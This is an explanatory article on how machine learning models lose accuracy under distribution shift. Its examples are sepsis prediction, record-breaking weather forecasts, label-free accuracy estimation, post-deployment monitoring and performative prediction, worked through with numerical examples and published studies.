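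The same event can be a concept shift for one model and harmless for another. The hospital's price rise changed the relation between the bill and the risk of readmission, so it made predictions less accurate for the model that used the bill but not for the one that used the number of nights.

### When the outcome becomes rare

Suppose a model flags 90% of the people who have a disease (its *sensitivity*) and clears 95% of those who don't (its *specificity*). Its developers test it on 10,000 people, half of whom have the disease. A clinic then uses it on 10,000 people, 2% of whom have the disease.

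| | Test set, 50% ill | Clinic, 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, alarm | 4,500 | 180 |
| Ill, no alarm | 500 | 20 |
| Healthy, alarm | 250 | 490 |
| Healthy, no alarm | 4,750 | 9,310 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 94.7% | 26.9% |

Accuracy rises in the clinic because the model is slightly more accurate on healthy people and the clinic has more of them, but nearly three out of four alarms there are false.

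The share of true alarms follows from Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is the share of people who are ill, the odds that an alarm is true are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

The second factor is 0.90/0.05 = 18 in both places. The odds are 18 to 1 where half the people are ill and 18 to 49 where 2% are.

Stated probabilities go wrong in the same way. If a patient's findings mean a 90% chance of illness in the test population, the odds are 9 to 1. In the clinic, the same findings mean odds of 9 to 49, or a chance of about 16%. Prevalence shift therefore changes $P(Y \mid X)$ by a known rule, so anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the probabilities. The AUROC stays the same because it compares a random ill person with a random healthy one, however many there are of each.

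All of this assumes that people with the disease are similar in the test set and the clinic, and that people without it are too. The assumption fails if the people without the disease were fit volunteers in the test set but have other diseases with similar symptoms in the clinic.

### A limit on the error in a new population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a model's error in a new population. Write $S$ for the population behind the test set, $T$ for the new one, and $\mathcal{H}$ for a class of models that answer yes or no. Then for every model $h$ in the class,

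$$\varepsilon_T(h) \leq \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S, T) + \lambda$$

- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the model's expected error in the new population, which is what we want to know.
- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its expected error in the old population. An ordinary test set estimates this.
- $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S, T)$ is the *divergence* between the two populations. Take two models from the class, and compare how often they disagree with each other in the old population and in the new one. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces. Checking whether two models disagree takes no labels, so unlabelled examples are enough to estimate it.
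- $\lambda$ is the lowest total error, old plus new, that any single model in the class can achieve:

$$\lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right]$$

If the old error is 5%, the largest gap in disagreement is 3 percentage points and $\lambda$ is 4%, the error in the new population is at most 12%. But $\lambda$ includes $\varepsilon_T$, an error in the new population, so estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from that population.

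The term $\lambda$ can be large even when the old error and the divergence are both zero. Suppose a model is perfect in the old population, and the new population has exactly the same inputs but every label is reversed. The model is now wrong about everyone. Any model that is right about a share $a$ of the old population is right about $1-a$ of the new one, so its two errors add up to 1, and $\lambda = 1$. If the labels had stayed the same, $\lambda$ would have been zero and the model would still be perfect. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so methods that estimate accuracy without fresh labels have to assume something about the labels.

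Ben-David and colleagues expect the labeling rule to differ little between populations in the applications they have in mind. Their example is adapting a spam filter to a new user, who receives different email but mostly agrees with other people on what counts as spam. This assumption is reasonable, but it rests on what we know about people and spam. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) repeats the warning that if $\lambda$ is too large, a model trained on the old population is not guaranteed to do well on the new one.

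The bound is also too loose to give a useful number in many cases. Estimating the divergence from $m$ unlabelled examples of each population adds a further term,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $d$ is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points to which the class can assign labels in every possible way. A simple linear rule with nine features has a VC dimension of 10. With 10,000 examples from each population and 95% confidence, this term alone comes to 57 percentage points. By contrast, 2,000 labelled examples from the new population give the model's error there to within 3 points, by Hoeffding's inequality, without any assumption about how the two populations are related.

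A model can't be tested on future data because the labels don't exist yet. David Hume argued in the 18th century that experience cannot establish that the future will resemble the past, because every argument from experience already assumes it. If a model has stayed accurate for ten years, that record is still only data about the past. It could be exactly the same whether the model stays accurate next year or fails.

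*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), a study of weather forecasts, makes the point that relationships a machine learning model learns from a finite sample need not hold under conditions that nobody has observed. Extrapolating well requires explicit assumptions about how those relationships continue, and some assumptions have much better support than others. Physicists have checked the laws of motion under an enormous variety of conditions, whereas the invented hospital has checked its readmission patterns only under its own conditions.

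### Weather that breaks records

Weather forecasting lets us compare these two kinds of support. Physics-based forecasts solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI weather models use decades of past weather to learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and they now often have lower average error than physics-based forecasts. Every year, some places get hotter, colder or windier than at any time in the training data.

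Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They divided the land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979–2017, the period that supplied the training data for nearly all the models. Any temperature or wind speed in 2020 that went beyond those extremes counted as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can account for many heat records.

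Over all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. For record-breaking weather alone, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time, with the largest margin at short lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. The underestimate grew almost linearly with how far the weather exceeded the old record. The results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

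Two replies in October 2026 dispute this conclusion. The three AI models are *deterministic*, meaning they give a single value for each place and time. Their developers trained them to minimise squared error, and the best forecast by that measure is the average of all the outcomes still possible. Suppose that, given everything anyone can know two days ahead, temperatures of 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44°C are equally likely, and the record is 41°C. The best forecast is then 40°C. It is 3 degrees too low on average on days that break the record (42 or 44°C), and 4 degrees too low on days that break it by at least 2 degrees (44°C). Even the best possible forecast by squared error therefore underestimates temperatures more as the margin over the record grows.

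A fairer test is how much probability a model gives to a record, which in this example should be 40%. Newer *probabilistic* AI models allow this test because they produce an *ensemble*, a set of several dozen possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the AI models still did better than the corrected ensemble on scores that also penalise false alarms.

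HRES, a single physics-based run, had much smaller errors on records than the average of the physics-based ensemble. Because both forecasts were physics-based, this supports the view that averaging explains at least part of the AI models' deficit, but it doesn't settle the question. Selecting days by their outcome can mislead, so Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

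Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. Their score covers only weather beyond the old record and counts both missed records and false alarms. At two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% on heat and 34–41% on cold. On wind, three of them beat it by 16–19%, and the fourth, a small version of the GenCast model, did 29% worse. The advantages shrank at longer lead times.

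The AI ensembles' advantage grew to 55–62% for heat that exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of the local monthly maximum. Only 28 cases were that extreme, and most of the gain came from days without such heat. The physics-based ensemble had predicted heat that extreme about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 cases, three of the four AI ensembles scored worse than the physics-based one.

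The results also depend on the reference data. No one measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of the weather, and the two common reconstructions often disagree about extremes. One contained 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the other 795,818, but Wessel and colleagues found only 317,268 in both. When Van Velthoven and colleagues rechecked Zhang's models for 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records against one reconstruction and larger errors against the other. HRES had smaller errors on wind records against both. The newer AI models did better than the physics-based ensemble against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where 50–52% of heat records exceeded all the AI models' forecasts and 62–63% exceeded all the ensemble's.

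The claim that AI models cannot forecast weather beyond their training records is therefore too strong, at least for temperature. But forecasting a local record may not require extrapolation, because these models learn from the whole globe and the same weather may be ordinary somewhere else. Wessel's team also counted records against 1979–2017, while Van Velthoven's team reports that the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021, so some of its "records" may have been inside its training range. Wessel's team doesn't rule out limits to extrapolation.

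Average scores were a poor guide to how well models forecast record-breaking weather. The AI models in Zhang's study had lower average wind errors than HRES, a physics-based model, but larger errors on record winds. Two of the AI ensembles in Van Velthoven's study were almost 20% worse than the physics-based ensemble on wind overall at two days ahead, but better on record winds.

### A sepsis warning at new hospitals

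Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which built a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company used data on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

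In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an *external validation* of the Epic sepsis model, a test on data from a place that played no part in building it. Across nearly 40,000 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital, the model's AUROC was 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, only 12% of whom went on to have sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* gives its sensitivity as 33%, which means it missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases.

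The change of hospital doesn't explain the whole drop. Singh attributes the drop to how Epic defined the outcome. Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out alerts that came after a doctor acted. Singh does not call Epic's analysis wrong, since the two analyses measured different things.

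A follow-up on 77,000 adults at the same hospital, which University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes, shows how much the timing matters:

| Predictions included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The researchers suspect the model relied on signs of the doctors' own suspicion, such as the tests and treatments they ordered. This shortcut would work at any hospital, so testing at more hospitals would not expose it unless the testers also left out the late predictions.

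The model's AUROC varied widely at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. Differences in sepsis prevalence alone would not have changed the AUROC. The model may have done worse at these hospitals because very ill patients without sepsis are hard to tell from patients with it.

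In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can adapt to their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. When they dated each case from the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so it appears to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions.

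The health systems still differed in ways that matter for use. On the model's scale of 0 to 100, catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at one system and 37 at another. The share of alarms that were correct ranged from 13% to 26%. At Michigan, 4.1% of the encounters in the test involved sepsis and the specificity was 83%. Bayes' rule therefore gives odds of (0.041/0.959) × (0.60/0.17), or about 0.15, that an alarm is correct. This is a probability of 13%, which matches what Wong and colleagues measured there, and it means that a model with an AUROC of 0.82 can raise about seven false alarms for every correct one.

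All four health systems had adapted the model before the test. The results therefore support Epic's procedure of training centrally and adapting locally, but they don't show how the model would do at a hospital that skipped the adaptation.

### Tests before use

Developers can replace the random shuffle with a *split by time*, training on earlier records and testing on later ones. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of the second version of Epic's model at a group of nine American hospitals. The team trained it on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023, then ran it on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. Doctors couldn't see the scores, so the scores couldn't affect their decisions. The AUROC was 0.89, and the team detected no decline over the period.

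A split by time tests a model only against the changes that occurred between the two periods. The large number of encounters makes the estimate for those months precise, but the test still covers only one step forward in time. Suppose a hospital repeats the test every year and sees no drop for ten years. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that record is compatible with up to a 26% chance of a drop in the eleventh year, at 95% confidence. Even that figure assumes that next year's change is a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones.

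Testing at new sites has the same weakness as testing in new years. If a model does well at four hospitals chosen at random, it could still do badly at up to 53% of hospitals. The sites must also define the outcome in the same way. In Dutta and colleagues' data, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The AUROC also depends on which patients are included. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

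To test a model *beyond its training range*, developers can hold out the most extreme cases, as Zhang and colleagues did with weather records. The invented hospital could train on patients under 80 and test on older ones. The result applies only to the direction and distance tested, and there are usually few extreme cases to test on. The test can also miss unusual combinations of features. A 20-year-old with ten earlier admissions may be within the training range on both features even if the records contain no such patient. Zhang and colleagues count a case as extrapolation only if at least one variable lies beyond its own training range. They point out that a broader definition, which counts any point outside the region enclosed by the training data, would probably include most new points when there are many variables.

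Developers can also state the *range of valid use*, the conditions under which they expect the score to hold. This statement covers only conditions that somebody thought of, and it leaves the excluded cases without a prediction. Epic advises hospitals not to use the second version's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four health systems. At Michigan, where the share was highest, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases.

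## Can a drop in accuracy be predicted or noticed without fresh labels?

Developers can often predict a drop in accuracy without fresh labels, but only by assuming something about the shift that unlabelled data can't confirm. The methods work well on some shifts and fail on others, particularly for groups of people for whom a shortcut the model has learned gives the wrong answer. A few hundred fresh labels are often enough to detect a large drop without this assumption.

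### Accuracy on the line

When Recht's team rebuilt the ImageNet test, the models lost accuracy but kept almost the same order. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern well beyond rebuilt tests. They trained more than 3,000 models, scored each on familiar and shifted data, and plotted one score against the other. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line. In one case, 162 models learned from satellite pictures taken between 2002 and 2013 and were tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018, and a line through their scores had an R-squared of 0.984. Training a model on more data or for longer moved it along the same line.

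The relationship is straightest after a change of scale called the *probit*:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + b$$

The probit $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area to its left, so it is 0 for 50%, 1 for about 84% and 2 for about 98%. Developers fit the line's slope $a$ and intercept $b$ to models they have scored on both kinds of data, then use the line to predict the new accuracy of any other model. For the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, $a$ is 0.842 and $b$ is −0.216. A model with 90% accuracy on the old test has a probit of 1.28, so its predicted probit on the new test is 0.86, which corresponds to 80.6% accuracy. For a model with 95% on the old test, the predicted accuracy is 87.9%.

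Miller and colleagues offer a simplified explanation in which the examples of each class form a round cloud and each model separates two such clouds with a flat boundary. The probit of a model's accuracy is then the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, divided by the cloud's spread. A shift that shrinks every distance to 70% of its original length also multiplies every model's probit by 0.7, so plotting the probits after the shift against those before it gives a straight line. Moving the clouds in a random direction changes little, because with many features such a direction is nearly always almost parallel to the boundary. But the argument requires the direction to be unrelated to the models. If the shift acts on features that some models rely on, as it does with shortcuts, there is no reason to expect a line.

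### Agreement in place of labels

Fitting the line requires labels from the shifted data, which developers lack. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a substitute that works for neural networks. The *agreement* of two models is the share of examples on which they give the same answer, and measuring it requires no labels. Across more than 20 benchmarks, when the networks' accuracy lay on a line, agreement between pairs of them did too, with nearly the same $a$ and $b$. The simplest version of their method has four steps.

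1. Measure each network's accuracy on familiar, labelled data.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of networks, once on familiar data and once on unlabelled shifted data.
3. Fit a line to the probits of these agreements.
4. Apply that line to each network's familiar accuracy.

On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the agreement line predicts 81.4% accuracy for a network that scored 90% on the old test, close to the 80.6% predicted by the line fitted with labels. A refined version of the method was off by 1.1 percentage points on average there, but by 5.5 points on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the shifted data come from a new hospital. Developers could have expected the method to predict poorly on Camelyon17, because agreement, like accuracy, doesn't follow a line there.

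However, a good fit doesn't guarantee a good prediction, because the networks would agree just as often if every label were reversed. Baek and colleagues don't fully explain why the two lines match, and the lines generally don't match for other kinds of models.

### Where the line weakens or reverses

Miller and colleagues had already reported Camelyon17 as an exception. Models with about 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% to 95% on images from the new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) reported that higher accuracy on familiar data sometimes went with lower accuracy on shifted data, both on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. In these cases, developers who choose the model with the best score on familiar data will miss the models that are most accurate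 on shifted data.

Wrong training labels are one reason that models with higher accuracy on familiar data can have lower accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares more than 400 models trained, with and without corrupted labels, on satellite pictures in which the region was a shortcut to the label. Without corruption, familiar and shifted accuracy rose together despite the shortcut. Among models that had memorised the corrupted labels, shifted accuracy fell as familiar accuracy rose. When training stopped before the models had memorised everything, the relationship was positive but weaker. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use features that have nothing to do with the right answer, and a shift can change those features. In a simulation with noisy labels, more training data raised familiar accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy.

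A linear trend between familiar and shifted accuracy can also hold on average while failing for most of the data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,800 models trained to detect any abnormality in a chest X-ray, then tested on 71,433 images from a different source. Familiar and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for images on which the models with higher familiar accuracy did worse, and found a set of 55,000 with a correlation of −0.60, so the positive trend over all the images came from the other 23%.

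Because a search for reversals could find some by chance, the team chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The correlation stayed positive on random sets of images and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversals. Reversals were much less common in some other datasets. In PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, the team found a clear reversal in only about 6% of the shifted images.

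These results suggest that the line partly reflects which shifts researchers chose to study. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the popular benchmarks contain no shift that makes shortcuts harmful, so a model that relies on shortcuts can do well on them.

A high R-squared can even come from broken models. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict income from text versions of census records, and many models gave everyone the same answer. Models that all give the same answer have the same pair of accuracies, set by how common that answer is in each population. Many such models at one point can produce a strong correlation that doesn't show how the two accuracies are related among the working models.

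### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another method, *average thresholded confidence*, needs only one model. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes it. Suppose a model gets 820 of 1,000 familiar examples right.

1. Record the model's confidence in each of its 1,000 answers.
2. Find the threshold that exactly 180 of them fall below, to match the 180 mistakes. Say it is 0.64.
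3. Run the model on unlabelled shifted data and count the answers with confidence below 0.64. If there are 260 in 1,000, the estimated accuracy is 74%.

The 180 answers below the threshold need not be the 180 mistakes, since only the totals have to match. The estimate on shifted data is correct if there are as many mistakes above the threshold as correct answers below it. If the shift produces more of these high-confidence mistakes, the estimate will be too high.

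On rebuilt versions of ImageNet, the better of the method's two variants misestimated accuracy by 0.8 points on average. The errors were much larger when the shifted data contained new subgroups of a familiar class, such as kinds of animal missing from the training pictures. On four such datasets, the average error ranged from about 7 to 18 points, though the other methods compared did worse.

### Why every such method needs an assumption

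Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness whenever a patient has a fever. Of 1,000 past patients, 600 had a fever, and the model's diagnosis was correct for 800. Of 1,000 new patients, 840 have a fever, and nobody yet knows who is ill.

| | Past patients | New patients, if a fever is as good a sign as before | New patients, if the illness causes fever as often as before |
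|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 600, of whom 450 ill | 840, of whom 630 ill | 840, of whom 810 ill |
| No fever | 400, of whom 50 ill | 160, of whom 20 ill | 160, of whom 90 ill |
| Model is right about | 800 | 770 | 880 |

The middle column assumes covariate shift and the last assumes prevalence shift. Both assumptions fit the past records and the new temperatures perfectly, yet accuracy falls to 77% under one and rises to 88% under the other. Any method that uses only these data must give the same estimate in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

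Without fresh labels, the accuracy of an arbitrary model can be determined only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumed kind of shift leave just one possible relation between inputs and labels. The methods can still work in practice. A good record on past shifts supports using a method on similar shifts, but somebody has to judge whether the next shift is similar.

### How the methods do across many shifts

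*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It tested how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, which is easier than estimating the accuracy itself. A method counted as effective on a dataset if the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy exceeded 0.7.

| Shifted data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Effective methods, out of 10 |
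|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and similar damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds photographed on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Ill women (CheXpert chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Earlier research had mostly tested such methods on artificially damaged pictures, on which they do best. The last three rows are subgroups for which a shortcut leads to wrong answers. Most blond people in the CelebA training pictures are women, so models learn to use a person's sex as a sign of hair colour and then confidently classify blond men as not blond. These mistakes can't be detected by looking for low confidence, or for disagreement between models that share the shortcut, because those models give the same wrong answer.

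To check whether subgroups are difficult in themselves, Yu and colleagues treated each type of object in PACS as a subgroup. No strong shortcut was tied to these subgroups, and thresholded confidence had correlations of 0.74 to 0.88. This fits the shortcut explanation, but the comparison uses different pictures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of shortcuts. The small sample in the CelebA test, only 180 pictures, may have contributed to the poor results there, but it doesn't explain why one method ranked the models almost backwards, with a correlation of −0.92.

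### Does success on one shift predict success on another?

Developers without labels for the next shift might test a model on another shift and hope that the result carries over. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined whether such results carry over for language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on a few dozen examples from one dataset and tested them at intervals on that dataset and seven others.

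Scores on two shifted tests may rise together merely because the model is getting better at the task in general. The team therefore predicted each shifted score $s_t^d$ from the ordinary score $s_t$ at the same point $t$ in training, and kept the remainder:

$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t)$$

Here $f^d$ is a curve fitted to the scores on test $d$. A positive remainder means the model did better on that test than expected from its ordinary score. If some models were robust in general, the remainders on different shifted tests should be positively correlated.

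Boglioni and colleagues found no such pattern. The correlation between two tests could be positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models showed no clearer trend. The largest OPT model, trained on one dataset, scored 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, where guessing gives 50%. Several OPT models scored close to chance on several tests, so some of the remainders may be mostly noise. The study also covers only one task. The results are still a good reason to test a model on several shifts before calling it robust.

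### Watching the inputs

Once a model is in use, its inputs are the easiest thing to monitor. One common check, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the share of patients below each value of a feature, such as age, in the old and new data. It flags a change if the largest gap is too big to be chance. Another check trains a second model to tell old records from new ones. If the second model does better than guessing on held-out records, the inputs have changed.

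With 200 records in each sample, the first check raises an alarm only if the gap is at least about 14 percentage points. With 100,000 in each, a gap of 0.6 points is enough, so a system that handles many records will raise alarms over changes that don't matter.

The inputs can change without any loss of accuracy, as when the invented hospital's price rise changed every bill but did no harm to the nights-only model. Accuracy can also fall without any change in the recorded features, as it can when the neighbouring hospital closes, and no test of the inputs can detect that. An input alarm is therefore a reason to collect labels, but the absence of one is weak evidence that accuracy has not fallen.

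### Auditing a few hundred cases

Fresh labels are often expensive but obtainable. Suppose a model that reads X-rays classified 82% of test images correctly, and its users want to know whether accuracy has dropped to 75%. They have radiologists label 200 randomly chosen recent images, and raise an alarm if the model got 155 or fewer right. The alarm goes off about 6% of the time if accuracy is still 82%, and about 81% of the time if it has fallen to 75%. Detecting a fall to 80% with similar reliability takes about 2,300 images.

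The sample has to be random. A sample of cases that users complained about, for instance, would give too low an estimate of accuracy. Estimates for small groups again have wide margins. If 15% of the patients are ill, the audit includes only about 30 of them, and the share that the model detects is uncertain by 25 points either way. The radiologists can label extra images from a group of interest, as long as they weight the results back to the real proportions, as the team at Meta did with scams.

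Repeating the audit creates another difficulty. With a 6% chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one in a year is 52%. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, describe a *sequential test*, which allows for any number of looks at the data. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \epsilon$$

$U$ is an upper limit on the model's original error, $\epsilon$ is the increase that users will tolerate, and $L_t$ is a lower limit on its average error since monitoring began. The limits are wide enough to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. The test requires independent data but makes no assumption about the kind of shift. It can react slowly because it uses the average since monitoring began. If a model has an error of 10% for 50 weeks and then 30% for ten weeks, the average is only 13.3%.

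Schirmer and colleagues extend the test to unlabelled data by using the model's uncertainty in place of its mistakes. Suppose 8% of the model's original answers were uncertain but right, and 35% of its answers are now uncertain. If no more than 8% are now uncertain but right, at least 27% must be wrong. The exact assumption is slightly weaker because it allows for confident mistakes, but checking it requires labels. The test worked well in the team's experiments, but its guarantee covers only false alarms. A model that becomes confidently wrong, like the ones that misclassified blond men, may never set it off.

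### Waiting for outcomes

An audit can't provide labels before the outcomes are known. The invented hospital learns whether a patient returned within 90 days only when the 90 days are over, so if something changes on 1 January, the first complete results arrive in April. Scoring each patient as soon as their outcome is known would be misleading. After a month, the only known outcomes would belong to patients who had already come back, so a model that flagged nobody would appear to be wrong every time. The hospital should wait until it knows the outcome for everyone discharged in a given week. It could also track returns within 30 days to get results sooner, but this is a proxy and may not change in step with the 90-day figure.

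Before anyone relies on a model, the hospital can run it in a *silent trial*, in which the model scores current patients but the staff don't see the results. Dutta's team tested Epic's sepsis model this way. The trial can reveal faults that don't show up in a test on old files, such as relying on a blood result that is in the finished record but arrives hours after the model needs it. If the hospital discharges 500 patients a month, collecting 2,000 cases takes four months, and the last outcomes arrive three months later. The trial then gives the model's accuracy to within 3 points for patients whose care it did not affect, so the estimate may not apply once the staff see the scores and act on them.

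## What happens to accuracy once people act on the predictions?

Acting on a model's predictions about patients can change their outcomes, so the model's accuracy can rise or fall even if the model and the patients stay the same. A test set can't reveal this in advance, because it records what happened before anyone used the model.

Suppose the invented hospital sends a nurse to every patient the model flags, and the visits prevent half of these patients' returns. Everything else stays as it was in the test set:

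| | Before the visits | With the visits |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who return | 50 of 160 (31%) | 25 of 160 (16%) |
| Other patients who return | 250 of 1,840 (14%) | 250 of 1,840 (14%) |
| Accuracy | 82% | 81% |

The visits prevented 25 returns, but the flag now seems almost worthless because flagged patients return about as often as the others. An auditor who saw only the new results might recommend dropping the model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a victim of its own success and recommends recording how often staff follow the model's advice. If staff follow it closely and accuracy falls, the treatment may be working.

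### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) defines a prediction as *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank charges applicants more interest if its model predicts they are likely to default, and the higher rate makes them more likely to default. The resulting shift in defaults depends on which model the bank uses, unlike a shift with an outside cause.

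They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using the model with parameters $\theta$. The model's expected error in use is its *performative risk*:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(Z; \theta)]$$

Here $Z$ is one person's features and outcome, and $\ell$ is the loss. The parameters appear twice because changing the model changes both the predictions and the data. Two kinds of model are of special interest:

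$$\theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}[\ell(Z; \theta)], \qquad \theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}[\ell(Z; \theta)]$$

The *performatively optimal* model $\theta_{\text{PO}}$ has the lowest error when each model is scored on the data that its own use produces. The *performatively stable* model $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ has the lowest error on the data that the use of $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model.

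In a simplified version of the bank example, half the applicants belong to a risky group and half to a safe one. If the bank charges everyone the same interest rate, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group default. Once the bank uses a model to set rates, the actual default rate rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point the predicted rate is above 50%, and falls by 0.2 points for each point it is below.

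| Model | Predicted risk, risky group | Actual default rate, risky group | Mean squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old records | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The safe group's figures are the mirror image. Retraining the first model raises its prediction for the risky group to 74%, then 74.8%, then 74.96%, approaching the stable 75%. The stable model is perfectly calibrated. The optimal model exaggerates the risk but has a lower error, because its exaggeration pushes the risky group's default rate up and the safe group's down, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain. The model with the lowest error in use therefore causes the most defaults in the risky group.

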